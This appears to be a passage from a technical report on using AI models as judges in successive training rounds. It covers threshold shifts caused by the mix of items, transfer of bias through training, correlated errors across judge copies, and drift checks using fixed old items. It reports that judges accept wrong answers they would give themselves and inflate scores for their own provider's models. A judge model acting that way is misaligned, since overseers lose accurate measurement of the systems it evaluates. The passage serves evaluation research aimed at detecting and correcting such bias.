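Judging an item on its own does not fully isolate it if the prompt contains examples with verdicts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and varied only the share of "yes" and "no" verdicts among a judge's examples. Using mostly "yes" examples raised the measured accuracy of the answers by 26.8 percentage points on one question-answering test and 15.6 on another, and the judge's acceptance rate rose well above the human consensus. Examples skewed equally toward "no" had no such effect, and balancing the examples removed the inflation.

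In a chain, the mix shifts toward approvals, which is the direction that caused trouble. If a developer drew examples at random from the third round and labelled them correctly, 98% would be approvals. Even a judge that saw one new output at a time could then become more lenient as the systems improved. This application to a chain is an inference, but keeping the examples balanced in every round is an easy remedy.

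### How a shift gets through training

A developer might also use one judge's verdicts to train the next judge. If the contrast judge supplied the labels in the third round, the new judge would learn from 215 flagged outputs, of which 196 were acceptable under the original standard. The labels would not show that the standard had moved. The new judge could apply the stricter standard even to an output it sees alone, because training would have built that standard into its parameters.

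*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a judge trained on a single teacher's verdicts inherits the teacher's biases, such as a preference for long answers, but it does not measure this effect. Kim and Choi's experiment provides some evidence that a judge's preferences can spread through scores alone. They gave a judge a preference for one animal and had it score lists of invented words or numbers written by a small model. The small model never saw the judge's text, but training it on the scores with GRPO shifted its preference towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 experimental settings.

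The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, and the model's sampled answers often didn't change at all. The researchers found no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. Their judge also gave finely graded scores based on the probability it assigned to each list, and such scores carry more information than a yes or no. When the researchers used judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive text, undesirable traits also appeared in the trained models' answers. These experiments didn't involve a decision threshold, and the trained models were not judges.

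A model trained on a judge's labels may not judge the way the original does. In *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026), researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 verdicts from a judge of exam questions. They tried three training methods, and none produced a model that was as consistent with itself as the original judge (93.4–97.4%) and could still tell good questions from bad.

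Rare flaws probably make this harder. The teacher gave a failing verdict on only 6.7% of the held-out questions, so a student that passed everything would have agreed with it 93.3% of the time. A new judge trained on a set with few failures can therefore become too lenient even if every label is correct.

*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) reports that a judge of answers about images, trained on machine-made labels, improved in each of four rounds, by about 10% in the first and 3% in each later one. Errors evidently don't have to accumulate. But the improvement doesn't show that the judge's threshold stayed the same, because the training pairs and benchmarks are comparisons between two answers, and a stricter standard lowers the scores of both alike.

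Nobody seems to have tested whether a threshold shift caused by the mix passes to a new judge trained on the first judge's labels. A developer could test this fairly simply by having one judge label the same 2,000 outputs twice, once among mostly sound outputs and once among mostly flawed ones, and training a copy of a small model on each set of labels. If the two copies flagged different shares of new outputs in single-item prompts, the shift would have passed through training.

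### Did a more permissive judge train worse systems?

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* examined a later stage, in which a judge's verdicts are used to train other models. The researchers used GRPO to train two small models to answer medical and scientific questions. Since Qwen2.5-3B judged more leniently when it checked all the criteria in one prompt, the study shows whether that leniency harmed the models trained on its verdicts.

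Batching the criteria slightly lowered the trained systems' scores on average, and the paper describes the downstream impact as limited. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the systems on a scale from 0 to 1. Batching gave the higher average score in 6 of 16 comparisons. Across the eight comparisons for each judge, it lowered scores by an average of about 0.012 with Qwen2.5-3B and 0.004 with GPT-OSS-20B. The largest single drop was from 0.371 to 0.332.

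GRPO probably limited the damage, because leniency that raises all eight rewards in a group equally cancels out. Batching did make the rewards less informative, because all eight answers in a group received the same reward more often in every setting.

The result is only weak evidence about the effect of the mix of items. The study batched criteria but gave each answer its own prompt, so a judge could not compare answers. Leniency also wouldn't cancel out if a developer kept every answer above a fixed score, or released a system once the judge flagged fewer than 5% of its outputs.

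Researchers have tested several links in this chain separately, including how the batch affects a verdict and how a permissive judge affects the system it trains. No study has followed a shift caused by falling prevalence through successive systems. The rates in the three-round example are invented, and the claim that such shifts would persist or grow is an inference.

### Copies of a judge share its errors

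Replacing people with models has advantages here. A developer can show a model one output at a time, keep the same version for months and rerun it on old outputs, which a human rater can't judge again as if for the first time.

On the other hand, a group of human raters contains people with different habits, and some of their errors cancel. Ten copies of one judge reading the same batch would be likely to shift together, so averaging their verdicts would leave the shift in place. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that n judges are worth if their errors have an average correlation r:

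effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) combined five small models with two prompts each to make ten judges, which chose the better of two responses. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had a correlation of 0.36–0.39. Exact copies that always give the same answers have a correlation of 1, so any number of them is equivalent to one judge.

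Models from different companies still make many of the same errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of the pairs, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Together they provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues found that these strong models shared fewer errors with small models, so a mixed panel provided more independent evidence, although it was slightly less accurate than the three strong models.

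*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) also compared models with people. On three tests of reasoning about short texts, nine models from seven families were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent judges, while human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 by the same measure. The comparison favours people because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 annotators had chosen. A mistake shared by most people would therefore count as correct, unlike one shared by all the models.

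These correlations concern errors on individual items, and shifts in a threshold may not follow the same pattern. In one sample of comments, batching made Gemma-4-E4B flag less and GLM-4-9B flag more, so a panel of both would have cancelled part of the shift. But the two models that Yao and colleagues tested shifted the same way, both showing contrast with the facts of past cases. People can also share a shift, as the Harvard students did when they widened "blue" as a group. A panel of people helps most if its members see different mixes or respond to the mix differently.

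Shared errors matter especially when the judge is an earlier version of the system it evaluates. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given it themselves. This inflated the measured accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from the judge's own provider. Agreement between a judge and its successor is therefore weak evidence that both are right. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) makes a similar point about models that may have learned to decide in the same way through shared training.

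Developers can combine human and model ratings. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes that a model rate everything and people rate a subsample, with more human ratings where the model predicts human ratings poorly. Missed flaws are hard to find in a late round. In the third round of the example, the assimilating judge approves 987 outputs, and a person would have to read about 80 of them, on average, to find one missed flaw.

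### Re-judging a fixed set of old items

A cheaper check, like the one Sunkavalli recommends for essays, is to have people label some outputs from an early round and give those same outputs to the current judge in every later round. Because the outputs don't change, any change in the verdicts beyond normal random variation must come from the judge or the rest of its prompt. Suppose the developer keeps 100 outputs from the first round, 40 of them flawed. At the rates in the example, the fixed judge would flag 39 of the 100 in every round. In the third round, the contrast judge would flag about 51 and the assimilating judge about 16.

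Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested a check of this kind for determining whether a falling score comes from a worse product or a stricter judge. When a newer version of Gemini replaced the old judge, the method correctly identified a change in the judge in all 60 runs. When the judge received a stricter prompt, the method correctly identified the change in 110 of 120 runs.

A common statistical method, which retests the latest scores after every new item, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. Li used a test that accumulates evidence over time and limits the total chance of a false alarm, however often someone checks it.

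*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of several judges scored the same research proposals. Each proposal was scored in a separate call, so other proposals could not have caused the differences. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. The new version of Mistral-Small gave 93% of proposals the same score, a problem that adjusting the threshold could not fix. About 200 calls on 48 selected proposals were enough to tell these kinds of failure apart.

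A small set can still give the wrong size for a shift. The shift between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations on the selected proposals and 0.73 on a larger pool. The shift between two versions of Gemma was 0.30 on the selected proposals but 0.11 on the pool, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Neither study tested the effect of the mix, and a developer who wants to detect it has to decide where to put the old items. If the judge sees them one at a time, they can reveal a shift that came through training but not one caused by the current batch. To detect a shift caused by the batch, the developer could place one old item among 24 current outputs in an extra batch and discard the verdicts on those 24. Comparing the two results would distinguish the effect of training from the effect of the batch. Putting all 100 old items into the ordinary batches would change the mix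 that the check is supposed to measure, because their 40 flaws would triple the number in the third round.

The old items must also stay out of all training data, or a later judge may have learned the right answers. Even public texts can pose this risk. Zhang and Yang found that the newer Qwen could recognise 29% of the proposals, compared with 12% for the older one. A judge that still handles old outputs well may also fail on new ones. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that most judges trained on the responses of today's models struggled with those of later models. Some newly labelled outputs should therefore be added to the set in each round, with their results kept separate from those of the original items.

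If the check reveals a shift, the developer can have one judge re-evaluate the stored outputs of all three rounds, shuffled together. The mix is then the same for every system, with 520 flaws among 3,000 outputs. A judge with a hit rate of 0.93 and a false-alarm rate of 0.08 in that mix would flag 420, 165 and 97 outputs from the three rounds. Those totals still overstate the number of flaws, but they rank the three systems correctly.
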